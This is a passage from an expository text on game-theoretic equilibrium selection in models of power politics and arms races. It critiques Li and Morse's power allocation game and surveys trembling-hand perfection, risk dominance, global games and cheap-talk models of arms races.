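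The three-enemies example allows a more familiar kind of deal. In one equilibrium, country 1 sends 4 units against each enemy, while countries 2 and 3 waste much of their power on each other and are both in danger. Suppose country 2 stops attacking country 3 and sends all 6 of its units against country 1, while country 3 sends 2 units against each enemy. All three countries are now precarious, and the payoffs rise from (5, 1, 1) to (5, 5, 5). Countries 2 and 3 have put aside part of their quarrel to contain a stronger country, as Britain and the Soviet Union did against Germany in 1941. A theory of power politics should not rule out such arrangements, because they are much of what it is supposed to explain.

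A better reason to doubt some deals between enemies is that a country could break them without losing anything. In the truce between countries 1 and 2, either side could add a unit to its attack and put the other back in danger, though it would gain nothing by doing so. The deal between countries 2 and 3 is firmer because each country has only one best response once all are precarious, so either would lose by breaking it.

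Even with such deals, coalition-proofness does not always lead to the all-precarious outcome. Suppose country 1 sends 4 units against each enemy, countries 2 and 3 each send 4 against country 1, and country 2 keeps 2 in reserve. Country 2 is safe and the others are precarious. Countries 1 and 3 would both like country 2 not to be safe, but at least one country must be safe as long as country 2 keeps a reserve. If they stopped country 2 from being safe, one of them would be safe instead, and the other would gain nothing.

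### Focal points

Countries may also converge on an equilibrium without talking, because something about it stands out. The economist Thomas Schelling called such an equilibrium a focal point in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960). He asked people to choose a time and place to meet a stranger in New York City without communicating. The most common answer was noon at the information booth in Grand Central Terminal. Any other place would have worked just as well if both people had chosen it.

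In another of his informal experiments, three people had to write the letters A, B and C in the same order to win a prize. Of the 40 respondents, 33 wrote ABC. Three people drawn at random, one from each role, would all have written ABC 55% of the time. Three random orders would match less than 3% of the time. In a game where two people each claimed a share of $100 and got nothing if their claims exceeded the total, 36 out of 40 respondents claimed exactly $50.

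In later controlled experiments by Judith Mehta, Chris Starmer and Robert Sugden, many people who were simply asked to name a year gave the year of their birth. When people were paid for matching a partner's answer, most named 1990, the year of the experiment, because they were looking for an answer their partner would also expect.

Between countries, a river, an old border or the way forces were deployed in the last crisis could play this role. In the two-neighbour example, country 2 might target the neighbour it fought most recently. This would help an analyst predict the target, but the countries don't need to coordinate on it, because country 2 chooses the target alone and its neighbours' best replies don't depend on the choice.

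The neighbours do need to coordinate on how much each of them sends. An equal division is the obvious choice, as it was for Schelling's subjects. But power comes in whole units, so they can't split a joint pressure of 9 equally. Country 2 is in danger if each sends 5 units, whereas if each sends 4, it is safe and both neighbours lose a point. So the equal division that works for them is not payoff dominant. If power were divisible, each could send 4.5 units, and the focal point would also be payoff dominant.

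In the three-enemies example, the countries must coordinate even after agreeing that all should be precarious, because three whole-number allocations lead to that outcome. If each country followed a different one, some would be safe and others could be in danger. Only one of the three is what Li and Morse call a balanced equilibrium, in which enemies match each other's attacks. Matching a rival's forces is a simple principle that each country could expect the others to think of. But with four or more enemies, there may be many ways to match attacks, and the principle no longer identifies a single allocation.

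Simple limits also stand out in arms control. Total disarmament is an obvious agreement, but it isn't always an equilibrium. In the settlement game of Caro-Burnett and colleagues, the countries may have to accept a limit of 5 instead, which they would need some algebra to find.

A focal point usually depends on details that the game leaves out, such as names, maps and history, so an analyst who knows only powers, relations and payoffs often can't identify it. It may also depend on a shared culture, and two hostile governments may remember the same border dispute very differently. After a crisis, an analyst can easily find a reason why the actual outcome stood out, so anyone using focal points for prediction should name them beforehand.

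## Choosing by small mistakes and by the order of moves

Agreements and focal points work only if countries expect the same things of one another. A country may instead choose an allocation because it does well even when another country makes a mistake. Reinhard Selten based a selection criterion on this idea in 1975. Li and Morse used a different approach for the power allocation game, letting countries allocate their power in stages so that each can see what the others have already done.

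### Weak dominance

One allocation weakly dominates another if it never gives the country a lower payoff, whatever the others do, and sometimes gives it a higher one. A cautious country has no reason to use a weakly dominated allocation. Such an allocation can still be part of a Nash equilibrium, because a country in equilibrium is certain of what the others will do, and they don't do anything that would make it regret its choice.

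In the two-neighbour example, country 1 gets a point if it and country 3 together send at least 9 units against country 2.

| Country 1 sends | Point if country 3 sends 3 or fewer | Point if country 3 sends 4 | Point if country 3 sends 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 or fewer | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 5 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

For country 1, sending all 5 units is never worse than sending less, and every smaller amount is worse in at least one column. Sending all 5 therefore weakly dominates every other choice, including holding back. The same is true for country 3.

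Weak dominance helps less with country 2. Each of its 30 best replies holds down exactly one neighbour whatever the neighbours do, so none weakly dominates another.

### Selten's trembling-hand test

Selten's test slightly alters the game by requiring every player to choose each of its strategies with at least some tiny probability, as if its hand might tremble. An equilibrium of the original game is trembling-hand perfect if it is the limit of equilibria in some series of altered games as these probabilities shrink to zero. In a game with finitely many strategies, at least one equilibrium always passes, though it may involve randomising. No equilibrium that uses a weakly dominated strategy passes.

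Suppose countries 1 and 3 hold back by sending 3 units each, but country 3 has a 0.1% chance of sending 4 by mistake and a 0.1% chance of sending 5. Country 1 then gets its point with probability 0.2% if it sends 5, 0.1% if it sends 4, and never if it sends less. These chances are tiny, but unused power is worth nothing, so country 1 loses nothing by sending more and therefore sends 5, as does country 3.

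Joint pressure of exactly 9 also fails, because the neighbour that sends 4 loses its point if the other mistakenly sends 4 instead of 5. It could have protected itself by sending more, without giving anything up.

That leaves joint pressure of 10. Country 2 can still use any of its 30 best replies, so 30 of the 570 equilibria pass. If it sends exactly 5 units against its target, the payoffs are (4, 1, 4).

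Payoff dominance leaves 20 equilibria, all with joint pressure of exactly 9, and none of these 30 is among them. Country 2 survives under only one of the two criteria, and the neighbours don't benefit from the difference. Like payoff dominance, the test doesn't determine which neighbour country 2 targets.

The test doesn't depend on literal mistakes, and governments rarely send an army by accident. *Lexicographic Probabilities and Equilibrium Refinements* (Blume, Brandenburger and Dekel, 1991) derives it from ranked beliefs instead. A player acts on its main belief about the others and uses its second belief only to break ties. For example, country 1 may be sure in its main belief that country 3 will send 5 units, while its second belief is that one of them will arrive late.

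The result depends on attacks being free. If each unit sent to attack costs 0.1 points, country 1 should add a fifth unit only if it thinks there is more than a 10% chance that country 3 will send exactly 4. As mistakes become rarer, this cost outweighs the benefit of guarding against them. All six equilibria that remain under this cost pass the trembling-hand test, including the two in which the neighbours hold back. The test therefore gives a clear answer here only if an extra unit costs less than the expected loss it prevents, which seems doubtful for real armies.

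### The test among three mutual enemies

The test doesn't determine who survives in the three-enemies example. All three whole-number allocations that leave every country precarious pass it, because each country has only one best reply in each of them, and a small enough chance of mistakes cannot change that reply.

Each country is still the sole survivor in some equilibrium that passes Selten's test. For example, suppose country 1 sends 4 units against each enemy, country 2 sends 2 against country 1 and 4 against country 3, and country 3 sends all 4 against country 2. Only country 1 survives. Country 2 could do equally well by sending 4 units against country 1 and 2 against country 3. It has a reason not to switch if country 1 is more likely to make a mistake in its attack on country 3 than country 3 is to join an attack on country 1 by mistake. Selten's definition allows any pattern of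 mistakes, so the analyst may assume this one.

The test removes every equilibrium in which some country is safe and none is in danger, including those in which countries 1 and 2 are both safe. All of these equilibria require a country to keep power in reserve that it could have used as insurance.

### Divisible power and payoffs that jump

Li and Morse do not use tests of this kind because Selten designed his for games with finitely many strategies, and a country with divisible power has infinitely many.

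*Equilibrium Refinement for Infinite Normal-Form Games* (Simon and Stinchcombe, 1995) had already extended the test to infinite games in three ways. In the strong version, a trembling player still chooses an exact best reply with high probability. In the weak version, the player chooses something close to one. The "limit-of-finite" version applies the ordinary test to a series of finite games with ever finer choices. Simon and Stinchcombe preferred the strong version.

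Even with continuous payoffs, the only equilibrium of an infinite game may use weakly dominated strategies. Simon and Stinchcombe therefore settled for a weaker requirement, limit admissibility, under which players use only undominated strategies or limits of these. Bajoori, Flesch and Vermeulen later compared these notions, also for continuous payoffs, in *Perfect equilibrium in games with compact action spaces* (2011).

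Payoffs in the power allocation game jump instead of changing smoothly. Carbonell-Nicolau (2011), in *Perfect and limit admissible perfect equilibria in discontinuous games*, worked on games with such jumps. He relied on a theorem that guarantees a trembling-hand perfect equilibrium under two main conditions, and the power allocation game meets only one of them:

- **The total payoff must never drop suddenly at a limit.** With the 2025 payoffs it doesn't, because a country exactly at the threshold counts both as having survived and as a success for its enemies.
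- **A player must be able to protect its payoff against very small changes by the others.** This is a stronger form of a condition called payoff security. It fails in the two-neighbour example when country 1 sends 5 units and country 3 sends 4. If country 3 sends 3.99 instead, country 1 loses a full point and has no power left to make up the difference.

Carbonell-Nicolau also found that equilibria in games with jumps can be trembling-hand perfect and still violate limit admissibility. He proposed requiring both.

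Further conditions are needed to guarantee that a pure equilibrium passes the test. Carbonell-Nicolau (2010), in *On the existence of pure-strategy perfect equilibrium in discontinuous games*, gives an example with continuous payoffs in which pure equilibria exist but none of them passes. One of his remedies is to require concave payoffs, which roughly means that each extra unit adds no more than the one before. The payoff from an attack in the power allocation game is not concave, because the early units add nothing and the unit that reaches the threshold adds a whole point.

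Li and Morse were therefore right that the general theorems don't cover their game. But those theorems only guarantee that some equilibrium passes the test, and an analyst can test a particular equilibrium without them. Suppose power is divisible in the two-neighbour example and country 3 might, by mistake, send any amount from 0 to 5. For every amount below 5 that country 1 could send, a range of attacks by country 3 would succeed if country 1 sent 5 but fail if it sent the smaller amount. Sending 5 is therefore still country 1's only best reply.

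Zhang and colleagues use whole units, so Selten's original test applies directly. Economists have often used finite approximations to apply it to other games, and *The Existence of Perfect Equilibrium in Discontinuous Games* mentions examples from work on public goods and credit markets. But the answer may depend on the size of the unit, and Simon and Stinchcombe considered taking the limit of finite approximations unsuitable as a general method. An analyst can check whether the unit size matters by making the units smaller. If each unit in the two-neighbour example is split into two half-units, the powers are 10, 18 and 10, and committing everything still weakly dominates committing less.

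### Allocating power in stages

Li and Morse proposed two methods in 2018. The more developed one turns the simultaneous game into a game with several stages.

*The Power Allocation Game on A Dynamic Network*, a short conference note by Li and Morse, describes a game that starts with only some of the friendships and hostilities between countries and adds more at each stage until the network is complete. At each stage, countries see all earlier allocations and divide power among the relations that exist so far. Their safety statuses count only at the end. Countries cannot take back power they have already sent, so new friends and enemies can receive only what is left in reserve.

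The longer paper, *The Power Allocation Game on Dynamic Networks*, also considers a rule that lets countries reallocate everything at every stage. Under that rule the last stage is the original game, so any of its equilibria can be the outcome. The stages can affect the result only if countries cannot fully undo their earlier commitments.

Li and Morse then keep only the equilibria that are subgame perfect, another of Selten's ideas. In the usual definition, each player has a plan for every situation that could arise, and the plans must form an equilibrium from each situation onwards, even if it never occurs. This excludes equilibria that rest on a threat or promise that a player would not carry out.

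Moving in stages solves the coordination problem in the two-neighbour example. Suppose countries 2 and 3 confront each other in the first stage, and countries 1 and 2 become enemies in the second. If country 3 has sent 4 units, country 1 gains a point by adding its 5, so it will add them. Country 3 can foresee this, so it never withholds its units. The same happens if country 1 moves first.

The stages don't determine whether joint pressure is 9 or 10. If country 3 sends 5 units, country 1 is indifferent between sending 4 and 5, and country 2's survival depends on which it chooses. Country 1 could use this as leverage. If country 1 plans to send 4 units when country 2 has already held down country 3, and 5 units otherwise, country 2's best move is to target country 3.

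### Does staging protect all three enemies?

The conference note applies the method to the three-enemies example. In the first stage, countries 1 and 2 can each fight country 3 but not each other. The hostility between countries 1 and 2 appears in the second stage.

Li and Morse conclude that no subgame-perfect equilibrium leaves a sole survivor. They argue that whichever of countries 1 and 2 had more power left in the second stage could overwhelm the other. The weaker country would foresee this and hold more power back in the first stage.

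Holding power back gives no extra protection, because a country without friends has the same support however it divides its power. The argument for holding it back would make sense only if troops committed on one front could not help on another.

A counterexample uses their own order:

1. In the first stage, country 1 sends 2 units against country 3, country 2 sends 4 against country 3, and country 3 sends 4 against country 2.
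2. In the second stage, country 1 sends its remaining 6 units against country 2, and country 2 sends its remaining 2 against country 1.

The threats to countries 1, 2 and 3 are 2, 10 and 6 units, so only country 1 survives. Country 2 faces the same threat however it divides its power, and it cannot threaten country 1 on its own. Country 3 cannot reduce the attacks on itself, and the best it can do is keep country 2 in danger.

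In the second stage, attacking with everything it has left is a best reply for a country, whatever happened in the first stage, because a larger attack never loses a point and a reserve never saves the attacker. If countries 1 and 2 both plan to do this, neither reacts to the others' earlier moves, so splitting the game into stages creates no new incentives. Therefore, every equilibrium of the simultaneous game in which these two countries keep no reserve is also subgame perfect. Each of the three countries is the sole survivor in at least one of these equilibria.

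### Two theorems that conflict

The note states its conclusion as a general theorem. If all countries are enemies and none is stronger than the others combined, then all survive in every subgame-perfect equilibrium, whatever the order of the stages. (The theorem excludes trivial orders.)

The longer paper also contains a theorem with the opposite implication. Under the same condition on power and the same rule against taking power back, Li and Morse claim that a suitable order of moves can make any chosen country the only safe one while all the others are in danger. The other countries fight among themselves first, and the chosen country enters afterwards.

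Their definitions explain part of the conflict. Li and Morse consider it impossible to write down a complete plan when there are infinitely many allocations. In the longer paper they define subgame perfection by the path alone, which is the sequence of allocations the countries actually make. In their proofs they check whether a country would want to leave this path, but they don't work out how the others would respond. The note's reasoning relies on countries anticipating such responses.

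The difference matters for the second theorem. Suppose countries 1 and 2 fight first, and country 3 is meant to be the sole survivor. Country 2 sends all 6 of its units against country 1, and country 1 sends nearly everything against country 2. Country 3 then sends 3 units against country 1 and 1 unit against country 2, leaving both in danger.

Suppose country 1 instead sends only 4 units in the first stage. Country 3 can still hold down both enemies, but only by sending exactly 2 units against each. Country 1 is then precarious instead of in danger, and it has 4 units left to hold down country 3. Its payoff rises from 1 to 5, so the original path is not an equilibrium if later moves respond to earlier ones. Country 1 has a similar move whenever it would otherwise end up in danger. Country 3 therefore cannot be the sole survivor in the order of moves that the theorem prescribes for it.

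The definitions don't rescue the first theorem, because the counterexample to it holds whether or not later play responds.

The path-based definition also admits too many equilibria in the two-neighbour example. A theorem in the longer paper shows that any equilibrium in which some pair of countries send each other nothing meets the definition, because the analyst can add that pair's relation last. This would include holding back, where country 2 targets country 3 and country 1 sends nothing. With proper foresight, country 3 would send 4 units and bring country 1 in.

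### Which classes remain

For its three-enemies order, the note lists four classes of outcome. In one, every country is precarious, and in each of the other three, a different country is safe while the other two are precarious. It then states that country 3 must be precarious in every equilibrium, which contradicts the list because one of the classes has country 3 safe.

The list is right on this point. Suppose country 3 sends 2 units against country 1 and keeps the rest, while countries 1 and 2 wait. In the second stage, countries 1 and 2 each send 6 units against the other. This leaves both exactly precarious and country 3 safe. Either country 1 or country 2 could have held down country 3 by sending 4 units in the first stage, but would then have had too little left to hold down the other.

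The class in which only country 2 is safe does not belong on the list if countries anticipate responses. Suppose country 1 sends 4 units against country 3, country 3 sends 4 against country 1, and country 2 waits and then adds another 4 against country 1. Country 3 would gain a point by instead sending 2 units against each enemy, because country 1 would then use its last 4 units to hold down country 2, and country 2 would send 6 against country 1. Country 3 has such a move in every equilibrium candidate of this class.

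### Equilibria that survive the loss of a relation

The second method in the note works in reverse, starting with the complete network and removing friendships or hostilities. A country that loses a relation returns the power it had allocated to it to its reserve and leaves its other allocations unchanged. Li and Morse call an equilibrium resilient if the resulting allocation is still an equilibrium at every step. They borrowed the term from computer networking, where it means maintaining acceptable service despite faults.

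The effect of losing a relation depends largely on which one is lost. The table compares two equilibria of the three-enemies example. In the first, enemies match each other's attacks and all three countries are precarious. In the second, taken from the counterexample above, only country 1 survives.

| Hostility removed | All precarious | Only country 1 survives |
|---|---|---|
| between 1 and 2 | still an equilibrium | still an equilibrium |
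| between 1 and 3 | fails: country 2 gains by sending 4 units against country 3 | still an equilibrium |
| between 2 and 3 | fails: country 1 gains by concentrating on one enemy | still an equilibrium |

Li and Morse state that every equilibrium with matched attacks is resilient. This is true here only if the analyst first removes the hostility between countries 1 and 2.

A much stronger criterion requires an equilibrium to survive the loss of any single hostility. In every equilibrium that passes, country 1, the strongest, is the only safe country. If countries 1 and 3 make peace, only country 2 can hold down country 3, so it must already be sending at least 4 units there. That leaves it at most 2 units to use against country 1, too few to make country 1 unsafe. Country 1 must also be holding down country 2 already, because otherwise it would redirect its power once its conflict with country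 3 ended.

In the two-neighbour example, no equilibrium passes this stronger version, because if country 2 makes peace with its target, it gains by targeting the other neighbour. Removing only one chosen hostility determines the target, which the trembling-hand test could not do, but it does not determine whether the neighbours hold back. An analyst who expects countries 1 and 2 to make peace would select the equilibria in which country 2 already targets country 3. Country 2 has no obvious reason to prepare for that peace, though, since it loses nothing by waiting.

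### Who sets the order?

Li and Morse present the influence of the order as an advantage, writing that a country's safety status becomes "controllable" through the sequence of relations and the rule for allocating power. They give the example of two drivers and two roads. If road A opens first, one driver takes it and the other takes road B, but the drivers swap roads if road B opens first.

No authority decides which countries quarrel first, whereas a road authority can decide which road to open. If the order comes from history, an analyst has to know it before using the method, and each country's commitments must be visible to the others and impossible to reverse. Troops already fighting far from home may meet both conditions, but secret war plans do not, because other countries cannot see them.

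Sometimes a country tries to set the order of moves itself. Li and colleagues cite Catherine the Great, who told her secretary in 1791 that she was trying to push Austria and Prussia into French affairs "to have my hands free". Her plan resembles the order in which a chosen country waits for its enemies to exhaust each other. But her rivals had their own reasons to hold back, just as country 1 does when it sends 4 units instead of nearly everything. If a country can influence the order, the analyst should model its attempt to do so as a move in the game, along with the other countries' replies.

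Li and Morse also suggest treating the order of moves as random, with all countries agreeing on how likely each order is. The prediction is then a set of probabilities that depends on those the analyst assigned to the orders. Each order may also still have several subgame-perfect equilibria.

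## Choosing when each country doubts what the other will do

The mistakes in Selten's test are so rare that they matter only when a country is otherwise indifferent. Both equilibria in the arms-choice matrix pass the test, because in each a country would strictly lose by changing its choice alone. Governments usually have larger doubts about each other. A government that thinks there is a 40% chance that its rival is arming has to weigh what it would lose by being wrong.

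### Risk dominance

In the arms-choice matrix, each country gets 4 if neither arms and 2 if both do. If only one arms, it gets 3 and the other gets 0. If a country thinks its rival will arm with probability $q$, its expected payoff is $4(1-q)$ if it stays unarmed and $3(1-q)+2q = 3-q$ if it arms. Arming is the better choice if $q$ is greater than 1/3.

Harsanyi and Selten based a criterion on this kind of comparison. For each equilibrium of a two-by-two game, they multiply the amounts that the two players would each lose by deviating alone. The equilibrium with the larger product is risk dominant. If both countries arm, either would lose 2 points by disarming alone, so the product is 4. If neither arms, either would lose 1 point by arming alone, so the product is 1. Arming is therefore risk dominant, whereas payoff dominance selects the equilibrium in which neither country arms.

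When the players have identical payoffs, as here, the risk-dominant choice is the one a player would make if it thought its rival equally likely to arm or not. Arming is risk-dominant here because it gives 2.5 points on average at those odds, while not arming gives 2. In 1988, Harsanyi and Selten gave payoff dominance priority when the two criteria conflicted, but by 1995 Harsanyi preferred risk dominance.

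The criterion also applies to the two-neighbour example, because country 2's best replies don't depend on what its neighbours do. Suppose country 1 sends either 4 units or nothing, and country 3 either 5 or nothing. If attacks are free, a neighbour that abandons joint pressure loses a point, while one that attacks alone loses nothing. The products of the neighbours' losses are therefore 1 and 0, so joint pressure is risk dominant as well as payoff dominant.

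If each unit sent to attack costs $c$ points, the products of losses are $(1-4c)(1-5c)$ for joint pressure and $4c \times 5c$ for holding back. Joint pressure is risk dominant if $c$ is less than 1/9, which includes the cost of 0.1 considered earlier. If $c$ is between 1/9 and 1/5, both neighbours would still do better under joint pressure, but holding back is risk dominant. The criterion doesn't determine which neighbour country 2 targets. The product of losses also doesn't apply directly to the three-enemies example, which has three players with many allocations each.

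### How slightly different information leads to one equilibrium

*Global Games and Equilibrium Selection* (van Damme and Carlsson, 1993) gives a reason, though not an obvious one, for a country to treat its rival's two choices as equally likely. In a global game, the players are unsure of the payoffs, and each has its own slightly inaccurate information about them.

Their argument uses a modified arms-choice matrix. Suppose each country gets an extra benefit $\theta$ from arming, which may be negative, so that an armed country gets $3+\theta$ against an unarmed rival and $2+\theta$ against an armed one. The original matrix has $\theta = 0$. If $\theta$ is above 1, a country should arm whatever its rival does. If $\theta$ is below −2, it should never arm. Between these values, the game has both equilibria if everyone knows $\theta$.

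Now suppose country 1 learns $\theta$ exactly, while country 2 gets a reading that is off by up to 0.1 in either direction, with all errors equally likely. Neither knows anything else about $\theta$. Whatever a country's own reading, it thinks the other's is equally likely to be higher or lower. The rest follows step by step:

1. A country with a reading above 1 arms.
2. A country with a reading of 0.95 thinks there is a 25% chance that its rival's reading is above 1, in which case the rival will arm. At this value of $\theta$, that is enough to make arming the better choice. The same applies to all readings down to about 0.91.
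3. Both countries can work this out, so each knows that a rival with a reading above 0.91 will arm. This makes arming the better choice for readings down to about 0.82, and so on. After 18 such steps, the readings that lead to arming include 0.
4. The process stops at −0.5. A country with this reading thinks there is an even chance that its rival will arm, which leaves it indifferent.
5. The same reasoning works upwards from −2. Countries with readings below −2 don't arm, so countries with slightly higher readings don't either, and this process also stops at −0.5.

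Only one strategy is left, which is to arm if the reading is above −0.5. So when $\theta$ is actually 0, both countries arm, even though both know that $\theta$ is far below 1. Making the readings more accurate adds steps but doesn't move the cutoff. The products of losses are equal at −0.5, so with very accurate readings the countries play whichever equilibrium is risk dominant.

In *Global Games*, Morris and Shin (2000) work through a similar example about two investors. They don't suppose that people reason through all these steps. An analyst can get the same answer by assuming each player treats the other's choices as equally likely.

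The argument needs some values of $\theta$, however improbable, at which arming is a country's best choice whatever its rival does, and others at which not arming is. If both equilibria existed at every possible value of $\theta$, the first step of the argument would not work.

This method also becomes less useful with more players. Frankel, Morris and Pauzner proved that there is still only one equilibrium with any number of players and actions if each player has more reason to choose a higher action when the others do. But that equilibrium may depend on how the errors are distributed. The three-enemies example doesn't meet their condition, because country 1 has less reason to attack country 3 if country 2 is already holding it down.

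### When public information brings the other equilibria back

The steps above work because each country has to guess what its rival has learned. Public information makes guessing easier. Morris and Shin therefore add a public signal to the private ones, with normally distributed errors in both. Let $\sigma$ be the standard deviation of a private signal and $\tau$ that of the public one, both measured as fractions of the range of $\theta$ in which there would otherwise be two equilibria. There is only one equilibrium, whatever the public signal turns out to be, if and only if

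$$\frac{\sigma^2}{\tau^4}\cdot\frac{\sigma^2+\tau^2}{\sigma^2+2\tau^2} \le 2\pi$$

In the arming example, the range runs from −2 to 1. If a published estimate of $\theta$ has a standard deviation of 0.3, private readings need a standard deviation of about 0.1 or less to guarantee a single equilibrium. If the published estimate becomes twice as accurate, private readings must become about four times as accurate.

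If countries' private estimates are not accurate enough, countries rely heavily on the published estimate and know that their rivals do too. They can then coordinate either on arming or on not arming, so the game again has two equilibria. Even when there is only one equilibrium, the published estimate affects behaviour more than its accuracy alone would justify, because it is also evidence of what the rival believes.

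*Common Belief Foundations of Global Games* (Morris and Shin, 2007) lists later criticisms of this approach. Public information often comes from the players' own behaviour, as market prices do, and can restore multiple equilibria. Analysts may also not know what signals players receive in real life, let alone how accurate they are. This is a serious difficulty with rival countries, which learn about each other from satellite photographs, published budgets and secret intelligence.

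### How a few committed armers can start a race

In a global game, countries are unsure about something that affects them both. In Baliga and Sjöström's *Arms Races and Negotiations* (2004), each country is instead unsure of its rival's cost of arming, which may include political or moral reluctance. Each knows its own cost, and the two costs are unrelated.

A country gets 0 if neither side arms. A country that arms pays its own cost $c$, and gains $\mu$ if its rival is unarmed. If it stays unarmed while its rival arms, it loses $d$. This loss is greater than any possible cost of arming, so every country would arm if certain that its rival would. A country with a cost below $\mu$ is a committed armer, meaning that it arms whatever it expects its rival to do.

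Suppose costs are equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 10, with $d = 12$ and $\mu = 0.5$. Then 5% of countries are committed armers. If a country thinks its rival will arm with probability $p$, it arms if its own cost is below

$$(1-p)\mu + pd$$

With $p$ at 5%, this is about 1.08, so nearly 11% of countries arm. But a country that faces an 11% risk arms if its cost is below 1.74, which raises the share to 17%. Further steps raise it to 25%, 34%, 44%, 55%, 69%, 84% and finally 100%. In the only equilibrium, every country arms. Reducing the share of committed armers doesn't prevent this as long as some remain, because each step raises the share that arms by at least a fifth.

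In general, an arms race is certain if $F(c)\,d \ge c$ for every possible cost $c$, where $F(c)$ is the share of countries with a cost of $c$ or less. Baliga and Sjöström call this the multiplier condition. It fails if low costs are rare enough. If $F(c)$ is $(c/10)^2$ instead of $c/10$, only 0.25% of countries are committed armers, and the process stops when about 0.3% arm. This gives an equilibrium in which almost every country stays unarmed, alongside the one in which all arm.

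These results don't depend on risk dominance. In the first example, suppose the two countries have costs of 8 and 9. The product of their losses from deviating alone is about 64 if neither arms and 12 if both do, so staying unarmed is both risk dominant and payoff dominant, yet both countries still arm. In a global game, a country with a reading that favors peace can infer that its rival probably has one too, but here a country can't infer anything about its rival's reluctance to arm from its own.

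Doubt rules out peace only if it is both wide and mutual. If both costs are almost certain to be close to 5, the multiplier condition fails and peace is possible again. Peace is also possible if one country's cost becomes public, since its rival no longer has to guess it.

### Messages that can be believed

Baliga and Sjöström then add a stage in which both countries announce "Hawk" or "Dove" at the same time before deciding whether to arm. The announcements are not binding and do not directly affect payoffs. In one equilibrium, some countries say "Hawk", even though Aumann's objection seems to apply because every country wants an unarmed rival whatever it plans to do, and so seems to have a reason to say "Dove".

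| Type of country | Message | When it arms |
|---|---|---|
| Very tough (lowest costs, including committed armers) | Dove | always |
| Fairly tough | Hawk | unless its rival also says "Hawk" |
| Normal (highest costs) | Dove | only if its rival says "Hawk" |

A country that says "Dove" has the best chance of facing an unarmed rival, but it can't tell whether a rival that also says "Dove" is normal or very tough. If it says "Hawk" instead, it will face an armed rival more often but will know what to expect. Fairly tough countries value this certainty most. They can arm fairly cheaply, so they would rather arm than risk losing $d$, but unlike very tough countries, they would rather save the expense when it is safe to do so.

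The fairly tough countries say "Hawk", so the countries that say "Dove" include fewer that a small fear would push into arming. The fear therefore doesn't spread. In the example with 5% committed armers, neither country arms in about 43% of encounters. This share rises to 85% if $\mu$ is smaller, so that only 0.1% are committed armers, and to 95% with 0.01%. Without talk, both countries always arm in all three cases.

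Talk doesn't guarantee peace, though, because there is still an equilibrium in which countries ignore the messages and arm. Since talk also makes peace possible, the analyst now has to choose between equilibria.

Baliga and Sjöström find historical examples of all three types. They count Winston Churchill's 1913 proposal for a pause in British and German naval building as a sincere "Dove" message, and Hitler's 1935 naval agreement with Britain as an insincere one. Ronald Reagan began as a hawk and later concluded successful arms control talks.

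### A less hopeful view of diplomacy

In *The Calculus of the Security Dilemma*, Acharya and Ramsay (2013) return to doubts about a shared fact, here whether military technology favours attack or defence. If it favours attack, each country is better off exploiting its rival whatever the rival does, as in a prisoner's dilemma. If it favours defence, the game has two equilibria, as in the arms-choice matrix, which fits their assumptions. Each country gets a slightly inaccurate private reading of the technology.

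With the payoffs of the arms-choice matrix, a country stays unarmed only if it is at least two-thirds sure that its rival will stay unarmed too. The rival needs the same confidence in the first country, which must in turn be at least two-thirds sure that the rival has this confidence, and so on without end. In one version of the game, each country's reading is off by at most $\xi$, and each further level of this reasoning raises the reading a country needs by $\xi/3$. No reading is high enough for every level, so the only equilibrium is for both countries to arm, even if both are certain that technology favours defence and that the other knows it.

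In the earlier example with $\theta$, the process stopped at −0.5 because arming became less attractive as readings fell. Here the payoffs stay the same however strongly the readings favour defence, so the process continues. Peace can return if arming alone is less rewarding. In the matrix, a lone armer would have to get less than 2 points instead of 3, which would make staying unarmed risk dominant.

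Acharya and Ramsay then let the countries talk. If only one can speak, they prove that talk makes no difference, however many messages that country can choose from. If both can speak but each has only two messages, they prove the same result only when arming alone is almost as good as peace. The arms-choice matrix doesn't meet this condition, because a country that arms alone would have to get more than about 3.7 points. They have no general result for when both countries can speak, so diplomacy with more messages might still work.

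Acharya and Ramsay explain their disagreement with Baliga and Sjöström by what the countries are unsure about. Countries with different costs also differ in how much they would give up for certainty, so some send the message "Hawk". If countries differ only in their readings of a shared fact, they lack this reason to send different messages, and all want to send whatever would calm the rival. Talks may therefore relieve suspicion about a rival's motives more than suspicion about what a new weapon makes possible. But Acharya and Ramsay also cite an example by Baliga and Stephen Morris in which talk helps even though the countries' information is related, so this distinction doesn't always predict whether talk will help.

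### When more weapons make peace harder

Doubt about what a rival will do also changes the effect of weapons. In *Conflict and Deterrence under Strategic Risk*, Chassang and Padro i Miquel (2008) model two armed groups that decide each period whether to attack. Both benefit from peace until one of them attacks. War is worth $F$ to a group that strikes first, $S$ to its victim and $W$ to each if they strike simultaneously. In a war, striking first is best and being surprised is worst, so $F > W > S$. Let $V$ be the value of permanent peace.

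If both groups know all the payoffs, peace is an equilibrium as long as $V \ge F$. More weapons make war more destructive, which reduces $F$ and makes peace easier to sustain. The victim's losses don't matter, because nobody expects a surprise attack in a peaceful equilibrium.

Chassang and Padro i Miquel then give the groups slightly different information about the benefits of peace. Even when this information is almost perfect, peace between equally armed groups now requires

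$$V > F + (W - S)$$

This is the condition for peace to be risk dominant when both groups expect it to last. The extra term, $W - S$, is what a group gains by striking at the same time as its rival instead of waiting to be hit. If weapons hurt a surprised victim much more than they hurt an attacker, this term may rise by more than $F$ falls. The following payoffs fit their assumptions.

| Weapons on both sides | $F$ | $W$ | $S$ | $V$ needed with full information | $V$ needed with doubt |
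|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| few | 90 | 60 | 55 | 90 | 95 |
| moderately destructive | 85 | 50 | 20 | 85 | 115 |
| extremely destructive | 10 | 6 | 5 | 10 | 11 |

If peace is worth 100, it is possible in all three rows when countries have full information, but doubt rules it out in the middle row. Chassang and Padro i Miquel suggest that this could explain why many people credit nuclear weapons with preventing open war between the Cold War rivals but blame automatic rifles for fuelling civil wars in Africa. Their conclusion about nuclear weapons assumes that war would be almost as disastrous for the country that struck first as for its rival. A country able to destroy its rival's missiles on the ground might not believe this.

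Inequality also has different effects in the two cases. With full information it makes peace harder, because the stronger group has more to gain by attacking. With doubt it may help, because the stronger group has little to fear from a surprise and the weaker one would gain little by getting in first. For unequal groups, peace requires both to prefer it to a successful first strike and

$$(V-F_1)(V-F_2) > (W_1-S_1)(W_2-S_2)$$

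Suppose again that peace is worth 100. If both groups have $F = 80$ and $W - S = 25$, the left side is 400 and the right side is 625, so they fight. If one group becomes so strong that its $F$ is 90 and its rival's is 20, and $W - S$ falls to 2 for both, the left side is 800 and the right side is 4, so peace is possible. But the weaker group still needs enough weapons to keep the stronger one's $F$ below 100.

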